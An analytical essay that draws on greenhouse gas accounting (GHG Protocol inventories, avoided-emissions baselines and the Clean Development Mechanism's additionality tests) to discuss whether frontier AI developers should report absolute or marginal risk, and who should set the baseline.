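# Avoided-emissions claims and baselines in greenhouse gas accounting as a precedent for AI risk reporting

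## Emission totals, avoided emissions and the two ways of stating AI risk

Greenhouse gas accounting means estimating how much carbon dioxide, methane and other warming gases a country, company or activity releases, and reporting the total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Governments use it to track their climate targets, and companies use it to inform investors and customers and, in some places, to comply with disclosure laws. The GHG Protocol is a family of accounting standards that two non-profit organisations, the World Resources Institute (WRI) and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), began developing in 1998. The Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, issued tradable credits to projects in developing countries for emissions they claimed to prevent.

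Greenhouse gas accounting deals with both the emissions an organisation produces and the emissions it prevented compared with a world in which it had acted differently. Similarly, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, can state either the total risk from a model or only the risk it adds to some baseline. If developers must report risk, which quantity should they report, and who should set the baseline? Companies, regulators and carbon-credit schemes have been dealing with versions of both questions for more than twenty years.

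### Totals and differences

An inventory lists the emissions an organisation is responsible for in a given period, within a fixed boundary. The organisation first decides which subsidiaries and sites fall inside the boundary, then sorts its emissions into three "scopes": direct emissions from its own chimneys and vehicles (scope 1), emissions from generating the electricity it buys (scope 2), and all other emissions along its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products (scope 3). To see whether it is improving, it compares this year's total with that of an earlier base year. Specialists call this attributional accounting, because it attributes emissions to somebody. A later note on Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, records that some now prefer the term "allocational".

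Scope 1 figures can be added across companies without double counting, because each tonne belongs only to the scope 1 of whoever runs its source. If every company in a region reported completely, their scope 1 totals would in theory sum to the region's emissions, as GHG Protocol's *Inventory and Project Accounting* points out. Scopes 2 and 3 overlap with other companies' scope 1, so a sum across all three counts many tonnes more than once. Gillenwater (2025) notes in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* that countries' inventories also sum to the global human-made total, if fuel for international flights and shipping is treated as a separate country.

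Resources' *Is accuracy the right criterion for updating greenhouse gas accounting standards* argues that emissions inventories allocate emissions rather than measure them, and that how to assign them is a policy choice. That seems right, especially for scopes 2 and 3. But once somebody has made that choice, an auditor can check the result against fuel bills and meter readings, without having to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

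Consequential accounting estimates how much an action, such as building a wind farm or replacing a boiler, changed emissions worldwide. It requires a baseline, which is a counterfactual estimate of what emissions would have been without the action. Avoided emissions are baseline emissions minus actual emissions.

The boundary also changes, to include only what the action alters. In Gillenwater's example, somebody replaces an oil-fired boiler with a heat pump before the end of the boiler's life. The building superintendent's drive to work is the same with or without the replacement, so the calculation excludes it.

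A company that puts solar panels on its roof can apply both methods and get two different answers, both correct. Suppose the panels produce 100 megawatt-hours a year and the local grid emits 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour on average. The company buys that much less electricity, and its inventory falls by 30 tonnes. The consequential method requires a different number, the emissions of the power plants that actually run less when the sun shines. If those are coal plants at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the panels avoid 90 tonnes. (These figures are only illustrative, and leave out the making of the panels.)

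The 90-tonne figure is weak because no one can ever check one of the two scenarios it compares. Both are predictions before the company installs the panels. Afterwards, a meter can measure what happens with the panels, but what would have happened without them remains a prediction. Avoided emissions also can't be added up across companies, because the panel maker, the installer and the owner of the roof can each compare the world with one that lacks their own contribution and arrive at the same 90 tonnes.

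The main reason to use the method anyway is that inventories are a poor guide to action. A company can shrink its own total while raising the world's if its decision pushes emissions outside the inventory boundary. It can also reduce emissions that its inventory doesn't count. In an example from the GHG Protocol's standard for companies, a firm burns fuel made from waste in place of fossil fuel. Its direct emissions may stay level or even rise, while a landfill elsewhere emits less gas. WBCSD (2024) similarly objects that the inventories of firms selling low-carbon products often grow as they make more of the products that help customers cut emissions.

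Gillenwater and Broekhoff (2026), in *A reporting statement for corporate mitigation intervention impacts*, also defend counterfactual estimates against the objection that they are too uncertain to use. An estimate of 100,000 avoided tonnes, give or take 40%, can still inform a decision. They concede that nobody could confidently distinguish two projects whose effects differ by 5%, but they think one could do so for many kinds of project if the effects differed tenfold. This is a good argument for using such estimates to choose between projects. It is a weaker argument for paying by the tonne, because a 40% overestimate means paying for tonnes that were not avoided, and it is weaker still if the project would have gone ahead without the payment (the problem of "additionality").

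### The factory with negative emissions

In another example with invented numbers, a refrigerator factory emits 1,000 tonnes in a year and sells 400 refrigerators, each of which will cause 2 tonnes of emissions at power stations over its working life. For comparison, the company chooses the kind of old refrigerator its customers have at home, which would have caused 5 tonnes over the same years. That is a saving of 3 tonnes per refrigerator, so the company announces that its product avoids 1,200 tonnes.

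Both figures could be reported honestly, but subtracting the avoided emissions from the factory's own emissions is misleading. The result, 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 tonnes, makes it look as though the factory removes carbon from the air. If the factory doubles its output without becoming any cleaner, its emissions rise to 2,000 tonnes, but its net figure falls to −400 tonnes, which looks like an improvement.

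If, for simplicity, the refrigerators' whole lives fall within one period, the factory released 1,000 tonnes and the power stations released 800 to run the refrigerators, so the atmosphere received 1,800. Adding the factory's netted figure to the power stations' 800 gives 600, which matches neither the actual total nor the total in the imagined world. The power stations' inventories are already lower because of the saving, so netting counts it twice.

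This is why Gillenwater warns against mixing the two methods in a single metric, and why the GHG Protocol has companies report avoided emissions separately from their totals. The two figures also cover different periods, because the 1,000 tonnes were emitted this year, while the 1,200 are a forecast over the life of a refrigerator.

Another choice is which rival product to compare against. In the table, the factory and its refrigerators stay the same, and only what the customers would otherwise have done changes.

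| Assumed alternative | Avoided emissions (tonnes) | Factory's 1,000 tonnes minus avoided emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's old refrigerator, at 5 tonnes | 1,200 | −200 |
| A typical new refrigerator, at 3 tonnes | 400 | 600 |
| The most efficient competing model, at 1.5 tonnes | −200 | 1,200 |
| The old refrigerator, but half the customers keep it running in the garage | 200 | 800 |

In the last row, 200 customers save 3 tonnes each and the other 200 add 2 tonnes each, because they now run two refrigerators. Practitioners know both problems well. Russell and Akopian (2019), in *Many Companies Inaccurately Estimate the Climate Benefits of Their Products*, advise a television maker to compare its new set with the one that buyers would most likely have bought instead, not with an older model with outdated technology. They also point out that an efficient tablet avoids no emissions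 if its owner keeps using the desktop computer. Avoided emissions can be large compared with a company's own emissions. They mention that AT&T set a goal of saving ten times the carbon that its operations generate.

An analyst could rule out some rows of the table with sales data or a customer survey. Others would remain, and a company that chooses its own baseline has an incentive to choose the top one.

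### Total risk and added risk

For AI, absolute risk means the total risk from a model or set of models after safeguards, with no baseline subtracted. Marginal risk means the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline.

SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has tried to quantify the risk from cases such as criminals using a model to carry out ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the expected harm with little or no use of AI, then the "uplift" that AI gives attackers, and from these work out the total. For cyberattacks they multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

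Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a hundred gangs each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Now suppose that all the gangs switch to a new AI model and their success rate doubles to 2%, even with the developer's safeguards in place. The model's absolute risk is the expected damage from attacks in which criminals use it, which is $20 million a year. Its marginal risk against a world without AI is $10 million a year, since the gangs would have done the other $10 million of damage anyway.

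Real estimates are much rougher. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such scenarios and found that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. They also asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate one scenario, and the answers varied far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers.

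Other industries state risk in both absolute and relative terms. American aviation rules set an absolute limit: a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. European transport regulators also apply a relative test, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes both approaches and reports that many AI organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk, a relative measure.

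One reason is practical. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data, while a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody knows the underlying probabilities. For example, a tester can give one group the model and another only a search engine, and see which gets further with a dangerous task. An AI developer can therefore often test for a difference, at least in what people are able to do, but has to guess at the total risk. Emissions accounting has the reverse problem, because a factory can meter its total emissions but has to guess at the difference it makes.

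There is also a reason of principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, states that such a model adds very little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and available elsewhere. Withholding it would protect hardly anyone. The framework acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with these baselines.

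As with the refrigerators, a lot depends on the comparison. In the ransomware example the new model's absolute risk is $20 million whatever the baseline. Its marginal risk could be any of these:

| Baseline | Expected yearly damage under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | $10 million | $10 million |
| The developer's own previous model | $18 million | $2 million |
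| A competitor's model with weaker safeguards | $21 million | −$1 million |

The bottom row is the AI counterpart of the negative emitter. A developer could truthfully report that its model makes the world slightly safer while criminals use that model to do $20 million of damage a year. In the middle row, the problem builds up over successive releases. Five consecutive releases could each add $2 million of damage to the level of the one before, and no single report would show more than $2 million.

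Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort baselines into two groups. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as new ones appear. They worry that under a post-AI baseline the risk added by each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline avoids this problem but gets harder to estimate over time. The world of 2023 left records, but as the years pass, "today without AI" becomes as much a guess as which refrigerator a customer would otherwise have bought.

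Williams and colleagues add human performance to the list of possible baselines, and note that some developers' policies allow comparison with competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues find no baseline that developers share. The law had not set one either as of October 2025, when Williams and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as leaving it unclear whether a developer may measure its model's risk against a competitor's.

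## How the GHG Protocol separated company totals from project reductions, 2001 to 2011

The World Resources Institute (WRI) and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) published the first edition of the GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* in September 2001 and a revised edition in March 2004. The Corporate Standard covers inventories of company emissions. It is not meant for calculating reductions to be sold as offsets, which compensate for emissions elsewhere. WRI's *The GHG Protocol for Project Accounting* (the Project Protocol), published in December 2005, covers those reductions. The Scope 3 Standard followed in 2011 and dealt with avoided emissions from products.

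### What a company must report

The Corporate Standard requires a company to report its total scope 1 and scope 2 emissions independent of any trades in allowances, offsets or credits. The company must also break the figures down by scope and by gas, name its base year, state its methods and disclose any sources it has left out. Reporting scope 3 emissions is optional.

Under the GHG Protocol, a company that emits 10,000 tonnes and buys 4,000 tonnes of offsets has to report 10,000 tonnes of emissions. It should list the offsets separately, under optional information, and say whether anyone has verified them. Reductions it made at its own sites and sold to someone else go under the same heading.

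The rule is less strict for reductions that a company brings about at other people's sites, such as the landfill gas avoided by burning fuel made from waste. Chapter 8 of the standard, which covers these cases, contains only guidance. A company may estimate the reductions with a project method and report them as optional information, in the same way as trades. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) summarises the chapter as requiring separate reporting, which is stronger than the 2004 wording. The difference is probably small in practice, because a company must report its total scope 1 emissions, and a figure with these reductions deducted would not be that total.

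The Scope 3 Standard treats avoided emissions in much the same way. According to the white paper, section 9.5 refers companies to project accounting methods for the estimate, and section 11.2 lists the result as optional information, separate from the inventory. The scope 3 total for the refrigerator maker in the previous section would therefore include the 800 tonnes that its products cause at power stations but not the 1,200 tonnes avoided, which the company could report separately.

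Companies can still report reductions in their own totals, but they measure them against a past year, called the base year. If a company buys or sells a business, outsources work or changes its calculation methods, it recalculates its base-year emissions when the difference is significant. Suppose a company emitted 1,000 tonnes in its base year, 300 of them at a plant it has since sold, and its remaining sites now emit 680. Its emissions have fallen by 32% from the original base-year figure, but by about 3% from the recalculated figure of 700.

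Ratios, such as emissions per unit of output, are optional under the Corporate Standard. It gives the example of MidAmerican, an energy company in Iowa that planned to add a coal plant, a gas plant and a wind farm by 2008. The company expected its emissions per megawatt-hour to fall but its total emissions to rise. A reader who saw only the ratio would miss the rise, which is a good reason to make the total compulsory.

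### How the Project Protocol estimates a reduction

A developer who follows the Project Protocol first defines the project's boundary by listing each activity, then its primary effect (the intended change in emissions) and its secondary effects (the unintended changes).

One worked example involves an invented cement company in Indonesia that plans to mix more limestone and ash into its cement. This would reduce the cement's content of clinker, an ingredient whose manufacture releases a lot of carbon dioxide. The company also plans to replace some of the coal in its kilns with rice husks and palm kernel shells. The primary effects are lower emissions from making clinker and burning coal. One secondary effect is the emissions from transporting the ash, which come to less than 1% of the primary effects. Another is that other users of rice husks might run short and burn fossil fuels instead.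 The example treats this risk as insignificant because the supply of husks and shells is about 1.5 times the expected demand.

A project's boundary includes effects at sites that others own, so it can be much wider than a company's inventory boundary. But it includes only significant secondary effects, and the developer decides which ones are significant.

To set the baseline, the developer next lists alternatives that could provide the same product or service, usually starting with plants built in the same country in the last five to seven years. The developer then chooses between two procedures.

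Under the project-specific procedure, the developer works out what would have happened at this one site. The developer sets out the barriers, such as high costs or a lack of trained staff, to each alternative, to the project itself and to carrying on as before. If only one alternative faces few or no barriers, it becomes the baseline. If several do, the developer chooses either the one with the lowest emissions or the one that would bring the decision-maker the greatest net benefits, ignoring any income from carbon credits.

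Suppose a developer wants to capture methane from a landfill and generate electricity from it, but the electricity would earn less than the equipment costs. Burning the gas off without using it would also cost money, and would earn nothing. If no law requires the landfill to deal with its gas, the baseline is to do nothing and let the methane escape.

That case is fairly clear, but many are not. Continuing as before usually faces no barriers, so a developer who describes enough obstacles to the project will tend to arrive at the existing, dirtier practice as the baseline. In the cement example, the company's cement is 95% clinker, and the project would lower that to 81%. The company could already reach 91% with its existing equipment. The project gets credit for a 14-percentage-point reduction in clinker content if the baseline is 95%, but only 10 points if it is 91%.

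The performance standard procedure avoids arguing about each project separately. The developer works out the emission rates of all the comparable plants and picks a level that similar projects have to beat. The Project Protocol illustrates this with five power plants that burn the same fuel and emit between 0.217 and 0.330 kilograms of carbon per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a new plant generates 10,000 kilowatt-hours at 0.200 kilograms each. Its reduction depends on the level:

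| Level chosen as the baseline | Rate (kg of carbon per kWh) | Reduction for the new plant (kg of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.317 | 1,170 |
| Average, weighted by output | 0.295 | 950 |
| 25th percentile | 0.227 | 270 |
| Best existing plant | 0.217 | 170 |

The developer must report the full range of emission rates and justify the level chosen as the baseline. That level should generally be better than average, which rules out the top two rows. The new plant's calculated reductions are still more than 50% larger with the 25th percentile as the baseline than with the best existing plant.

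The last step is the arithmetic. For each year,

reduction = sum over all activities of [primary effects + significant secondary effects],

where each effect is baseline emissions minus project emissions. A secondary effect that raises emissions therefore enters as a negative number. To get the baseline emissions for a plant like the one above, the developer multiplies the baseline rate by the project's own output. This assumes that other suppliers would have produced the same amount if the project had never existed. The assumption is reasonable for a small plant on a large grid, but less so for a project big enough to change prices, and the developer has to explain any exception.

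A baseline is also valid only for a set period, after which the developer must either draw up a new one or stop claiming reductions. During that period, the developer monitors the project's emissions and checks whether the baseline's assumptions still hold, for instance whether a new law requires what the project does.

### What it leaves to carbon-credit programmes

Additionality matters most when somebody uses a reduction as permission to emit. The Project Protocol gives the example of a programme that caps a group of factories at 15,000 tonnes while sources outside the cap emit 50,000, for a total of 65,000. The factories then buy credits for 2,500 tonnes from projects outside the cap, so they can emit 17,500. If the programme caused those projects to cut emissions by 2,500 tonnes, sources outside the cap emit 47,500 and the total is still 65,000. If the projects would have gone ahead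 anyway, those sources still emit 50,000 and the total rises to 67,500.

The Project Protocol doesn't require a developer to demonstrate additionality as a separate step. Under the project-specific procedure, a project is additional if the baseline is something other than the project itself. Under the performance standard procedure, any project that beats the chosen level counts as additional, in the hope that a strict enough level will exclude most projects that would have gone ahead anyway. The Project Protocol also describes five further tests, such as whether the law already requires the project and whether it would be a poor investment without credits. All five are optional because experts did not agree on which were valid. The Clean Development Mechanism, by contrast, had to decide on its own tests.

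WRI and the WBCSD regarded the strictness of these rules as a policy choice with no technically correct answer. Stricter rules generally exclude more projects that don't deserve credit, but also more that do. A programme that mainly wants to protect its emissions target may choose strict rules, while one that wants to start a market may choose moderate ones. Programmes can also decide which baseline procedure to use, how far to trace secondary effects, how long a baseline lasts and whether to update it during that time.

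This division of labour seems sensible, but it lets a claim comply fully with the Project Protocol whether its baseline is strict or generous. Two developers with identical plants could therefore publish figures of 270 and 170 kilograms. Where no programme has made these choices, the developer makes them, and the main safeguard is that the developer has to explain them. The protocol has no explicit requirement on how to handle uncertainty, and outside verification is voluntary. According to GHG Protocol's *Project Protocol* page, the 2005 text remains in force until a version revised with the International Organization for Standardization replaces it.

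### Why keep the two figures apart?

The most practical reason to keep company totals separate from project reductions is to avoid double counting. Suppose a factory cuts its emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 900 and sells the difference as credits to an airline that emits 5,000. Together they emit 5,900 tonnes. If the airline subtracted the credits, it would report 4,900, and the two reports would add up to only 5,800 because both companies had counted the same 100-tonne reduction. Under the Corporate Standard, the airline reports 5,000 and lists the credits separately, and the factory should disclose that it has sold its reduction. GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) still addresses this problem, with a chapter on how companies should track their targets when a credit was generated in their own operations or value chain.

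Subtracting project reductions from a company's total would also distort comparisons over time. A company that emits 1,000 tonnes every year and subtracts 300 for a project would report 700. If the baseline expired and a stricter one cut the reduction to 100, the company would report 900, although nothing at its sites had changed.

The other reason is that a verifier can't measure a hypothetical baseline. The Corporate Standard's rule of thumb is that an error is misleading if it exceeds 5% of the inventory of the part of the company under review. A verifier could confirm the new power plant's output and emissions to well within 5%, but no measurement could settle whether it saved 270 kilograms or 170. If the company merged the savings into its inventory, its total would become as uncertain as the baseline.

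### How solid is a company's total?

Inventories also have weaknesses. Companies calculate many of their emissions from average factors instead of measuring them directly. They also have some choice over the boundary. Since 2004 a company has been able to report either its ownership share of each business's emissions or all the emissions of the businesses it controls. If it owns 40% of a joint venture that another firm controls, and the venture emits 1,000 tonnes, the company reports 400 tonnes in scopes 1 and 2 by the first method and none by the second. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had been verifying inventories for ten years by 2004, found most companies' 1990 data too unreliable to use for a base year.

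These problems are manageable. A company has to disclose its boundary and methods and apply them consistently, so the trend in its reported emissions can be informative even when the total is debatable. If a better emission factor becomes available, the company can recalculate earlier years with it.

A harder objection to answer is that a falling total doesn't show that the company caused a fall in global emissions. BP had its business units sort changes in their emissions into six categories, only one of which was for "real reductions", such as better efficiency or cleaner fuel. The others included closures, sales of businesses, changes in production and changes in estimation methods. Indirect emissions can also fall without a global reduction. If a company's staff fly less, its scope 3 emissions fall, but the plane may take off anyway with somebody else in the seat.

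Even the Corporate Standard blurs the line in places. Its chapter on reductions includes a case study of Alcoa, an aluminium company that bought renewable energy certificates to match the electricity used at four of its offices. The case study credits the purchase with avoiding more than 6,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and gives no baseline to show that the generators would have produced less renewable electricity without Alcoa's money. (How to count such certificates in scope 2 later became a dispute of its own.)

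WRI and the WBCSD anticipated the point about the empty seat and wrote that doubts about accuracy should not stop companies from reporting indirect emissions, as long as the accounts recognise activities that change global emissions in aggregate. One empty seat doesn't cancel a flight, but airlines will probably run fewer flights if thousands of companies cut their travel. For companies that need a more accurate figure for what they achieved, they suggested a separate assessment with a project method. The 2026 white paper similarly keeps the physical inventory as the foundation of reporting, although it acknowledges that changes in inventory totals can't always show companies what helps the atmosphere.

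This defends the inventory well as a record of emissions, especially for scope 1, but less well as a measure of what a company has achieved. Gillenwater and Broekhoff observe that scope 3 inventories often don't respond to specific efforts to cut emissions. If a company pays for a supplier's new furnace but calculates its scope 3 emissions from an industry average, its total may not change, so it has an honest reason to want a second figure.

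## Additionality tests in the Clean Development Mechanism and what they let through

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) had to settle the questions that the Project Protocol left open, because its credits were permission to emit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. A wind farm in India could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided, and a European power company that bought the credit could emit one tonne more. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, expect the scheme to have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, roughly the number of tonnes that the United States and Europe together emitted in 2019.

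### How a project earned credits

A developer first wrote a project design document, which described the project and argued that it was additional. The host country's government then had to approve the project. Next, an auditor chosen and paid by the developer checked the document, a step called validation. If the auditor was satisfied, the project went to the CDM's ten-member Executive Board, which decided whether to register it. Once the project was running, the developer monitored its results, an auditor verified them, and the Board issued the credits.

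The number of credits came from a short formula:

reductions = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage,

where leakage means emissions that the project causes elsewhere, for instance when production moves to another factory. A wind farm burns no fuel, so its credits are roughly the electricity it sells multiplied by the emission rate of the local grid. But if the wind farm would have existed anyway, the correct number of credits is zero.

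Suppose a project has a baseline of 130 tonnes, emits 25 and causes 5 tonnes of leakage. It earns 100 credits. If emissions without the project would really have been 80 tonnes, it avoided only 50. The buyer uses the credits to emit 100 tonnes more, so global emissions rise by 50 tonnes.

### The additionality tool, step by step

The Executive Board published an "additionality tool" that most large projects followed. The developer listed the alternatives to the project, then showed either that the project was a poor investment without credits (investment analysis) or that some other obstacle blocked it (barrier analysis). The developer also had to show that similar projects were not already common. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined these tests for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*. They concluded that developers know more about their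 own projects than outsiders do, and that better rules could hardly fix this problem.

A separate rule required developers to show that they had considered the CDM before they started. Early on, only 36% of the projects seeking retroactive credits provided such evidence, and some documents were reportedly backdated. From August 2008, developers instead had to notify the authorities within 180 days of starting. This requirement excludes developers who had never thought of the CDM, but not those who knew about it and would have built the project anyway.

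As under the Project Protocol, the developer lists alternatives to the project, such as a coal plant in place of a wind farm. Only the developer knows which alternatives it was seriously considering. For example, a factory may prefer a gas boiler to a coal boiler because it costs less to install and is more flexible, even if gas is the more expensive fuel. If the factory emphasizes fuel prices in its documents, coal looks like the obvious choice and the gas boiler looks additional.

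Government policy makes additionality harder to test. If a subsidy already makes wind power profitable, a wind farm would probably go ahead without credits. But if the CDM takes the subsidy into account, developers lose their credits when their government introduces one. Cames and colleagues call this an unsolvable dilemma, because the scheme either rewards projects that policy would have produced anyway or discourages governments from adopting the policy. They think rewarding such projects is probably the greater danger, and would include these policies in the baseline.

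More than three-quarters of all projects used the investment analysis test. For a project with no income apart from credits, such as burning off landfill methane, the developer only had to show that doing nothing would cost less. Most other developers calculated the project's internal rate of return, which is roughly the yearly percentage it earns on the money invested, and compared it with a benchmark. If the return without credits was below the benchmark, the project counted as one that investors would have turned down.

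A hypothetical wind farm costs €100 million and will earn €10.5 million a year, after running costs, for 20 years. Its return is 8.4%, above the benchmark of 8%, so it is a good investment without credits and should get none. But if the developer forecasts 5% less income and a 5% higher construction cost, the calculated return falls to 7.1% and the wind farm qualifies. Adding €1.2 million a year from credits raises that return to 8.6%, so the credits appear to have made the investment worthwhile.

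An auditor would struggle to object, because both forecasts are within the normal range for such projects. The developer has the wind measurements, the contractors' quotes and the calculation it showed its bank. Some developers admitted to using one version of the calculation for the CDM and another for lenders. The CDM did not require developers to declare that their figures were true, although some other credit schemes did.

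As a safeguard, developers had to vary any item that made up more than 20% of total costs or revenues and report how the return changed. In the example, 10% more income would lift the stated return to 8.3% and expose the problem. But nearly all the developers in a random sample of 30 projects dismissed even a 10% change as implausible, and none considered two changes at once.

Cames and colleagues also looked for signs that developers chose their inputs to get a particular result. In China, 99% of wind projects used a benchmark of 8%, which came from government rules of 2002 and 2003. Most reported a return of 6–7% without credits and 8–10% with them, with many just above 8%. This pattern could be innocent, since projects that stay below 8% even with credits don't get built. That explanation fits less well for about 70 projects that had returns of only 4–6% without credits and reached 8%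 by assuming credit prices as high as €17. The median assumption among all registered projects was €10.

This is evidence that developers used optimistic inputs, but not quite that they cheated on the test. The tool didn't require them to show that credits would lift the return above the benchmark, so they didn't need the high prices to pass. The median price they assumed was also in line with industry forecasts. The test's larger weakness is that credits typically added only two or three percentage points to a wind farm's return, and ordinary uncertainty about costs, wind and electricity prices can easily be that large. Governments also build power plants for energy security and other reasons that a calculation of returns leaves out.

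Project documents improved. More than 80% of a sample of 29 projects examined in 2014 gave detailed figures for costs and revenues, compared with fewer than half in 2007. An outsider could therefore repeat the calculation, but still could not tell whether the developer believed the figures.

In a **barrier analysis**, the developer names an obstacle to the project, such as a lack of finance, an unfamiliar technology or a shortage of skilled staff, and shows that it would not prevent at least one of the alternatives. Most investments face obstacles, so the existence of one does not show that it would have stopped the project. Only the developer knows whether it would have. A company could cite a shortage of engineers even if it had already found the ones it needed.

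Schneider (2009), in *Assessing the additionality of CDM projects*, evaluated 93 registered projects and found the barrier analysis highly subjective and difficult to validate. Developers often failed to support their key assumptions with credible documents, and Schneider judged additionality questionable in a considerable number of cases. This finding concerns the quality of the arguments, since a developer who argued poorly may still have needed the revenue from carbon credits. The Board later told developers to put a monetary value on barriers where possible and include them in the investment analysis, and the separate barrier test became less important.

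The last step, the common practice test, applied only to large projects and relied on facts about the whole sector. Under guidelines from 2011, a project was common practice if more than 20% of the comparable plants in the area, and more than three of them, used a similar technology. The developer had less private information to exploit in this step, but could still choose among several definitions.

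One was the area, which by default was the whole country. Yet 24 of the 30 projects that Cames and colleagues sampled used a smaller area, such as a province. Chinese wind developers argued that electricity tariffs and other conditions differed between provinces. But China had set its wind tariffs nationally since 2009, in four bands based on how windy a place was. The developer could also call another plant "different" if, for example, its cost per unit of output differed by 20%.

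The rules also left other CDM projects out of the count. Suppose a country has 100 power plants of similar size, including 60 wind farms, 55 of which are in the CDM. The developer excludes those 55 and counts 5 wind farms among the remaining 45 plants, or 11%, so wind power passes as uncommon even though most of the country's plants are wind farms. The rule has some logic, because wind farms that exist only because of credits don't show that wind is viable without credits. But it assumes that the earlier additionality decisions were correct.

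### Auditors and the Executive Board

Validation by auditors was supposed to make up for what the regulator did not know, but an auditor that rejected many projects risked losing customers to one that didn't. Four companies handled more than 70% of applications. According to Calel and colleagues, auditors passed almost every project that had its government's approval, and the Board registered over 95% of those that reached it. In the sample of 30 common practice analyses, the auditors of nine projects only repeated what the developer had written.

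Some of the other evidence is anecdotal. Calel and colleagues quote a 2008 cable from the American consulate in Mumbai, later published by WikiLeaks, in which an auditor urges companies to find "innovative" ways to qualify. The cable also reports that an Indian official who then chaired the Executive Board admitted that India's own approval authority took the developer "at his word" on additionality. When the Board formally inspected one of the four large auditors, the company could not show that qualified experts had taken part in its validations.

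The Board had little time to repeat the auditors' checks. In the busiest year it had to decide on nearly 15 applications per working day. Its members came from countries that hosted projects or bought credits, and an analysis of 1,000 early projects found that decisions favoured applications from members' own countries.

Judging whether the tests failed requires examining the projects themselves, because a high approval rate could also mean that developers submitted only projects that deserved to pass.

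### Wind farms that needed no help

Calel and colleagues tested additionality for 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 were registered with the CDM. They looked for pairs of wind farms built in the same state and year, one with credits and one without, rather than estimating rates of return. If the farm with credits was at least as large, as windy and as close to the electricity grid as the other, it should have been at least as profitable. Since the other farm was built without credits, the one with credits would very probably have been built without them too.

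For example, a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, got credits in 2011. Ten miles away, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm the same year without credits. The smaller farm produced about 5% less per megawatt because of weaker wind, and was three miles farther from a substation.

The researchers found such a counterpart for 257 of the 476 registered wind farms. These 257 received about 27 million of an estimated 53 million credits, or 52%. The researchers call this share a minimum, because a project may not have needed credits even if it has no such obvious counterpart. They also compared the CDM with a lottery that randomly assigned the same number of registrations each year. In 996 of every 1,000 draws, obviously profitable wind farms received fewer credits under the lottery than under the CDM.

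The likely reason is that the Indian government preferred large wind farms in windy places, which contribute more to the country's development but need a subsidy least. This was a reasonable aim, but it was different from ensuring additionality, and neither the auditors nor the Board corrected for it.

The 52% estimate assumes that wind farms in the same state and year differ in no other way that matters much for profit. The researchers could not match about 200 approved applications to a wind farm, probably in part because some were too unprofitable to build. Only 6.8% of these applications would have counted as obviously profitable, which supports the assumption.

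Stricter comparisons give lower figures. Requiring two inferior wind farms instead of one reduces the share of registered projects with a counterpart from 54% to 31%. Comparing only within the same village and year reduces it to 13%, although many villages did not have both kinds of wind farm. Credits may also have made a wind farm larger without deciding whether it went ahead. Under the most generous version of that assumption, about 8 million credits were unneeded, and the lottery outperforms the CDM in only 28% of draws. "At least 52%" is therefore a minimum only if the basic assumption holds, but none of the checks eliminates the problem.

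The 27 million credits led to 27 million extra tonnes of emissions if polluters used all of them to emit more and the CDM had no wider effects. It may have had wider effects, for instance by helping to establish a wind industry that later built projects without credits. Calel and colleagues calculate that each of the remaining credits would have had to avoid 2.12 tonnes to make up for the extra emissions. They consider this possible in theory, but it would mean that the projects behind those credits were responsible for half of India's wind capacity outside the CDM.

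They also apply the Indian rate to the whole CDM and arrive at 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. That figure is much less reliable, because the CDM also covered landfills and chemical plants, where the economics are completely different. Other projects might have been worse, since the researchers chose Indian wind power partly because experts had expected the CDM to work well there.

### Which kinds of project were likely to be additional?

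Cames and colleagues assessed most of the main CDM project types. For each type, they examined the rules that applied, the costs, the income from credits and how common such projects already were. They then rated how likely each type's credits were to represent reductions that were additional and not overestimated. Their analysis covered 76% of CDM projects and 85% of the credits that the scheme could supply from 2013 to 2020.

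They gave a low rating to 85% of the projects and 73% of the potential credits. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits got a high rating, and the rest were in between. The table shows the larger project types except HFC-23 projects, whose rating depended on which version of the rules a plant used. HFC-23 is an industrial waste gas.

| Project type | Likelihood that credits are sound | Potential credits, 2013–2020 (millions) | Main reason |
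|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | Low | 1,669 | Often competitive with fossil fuels and already common |
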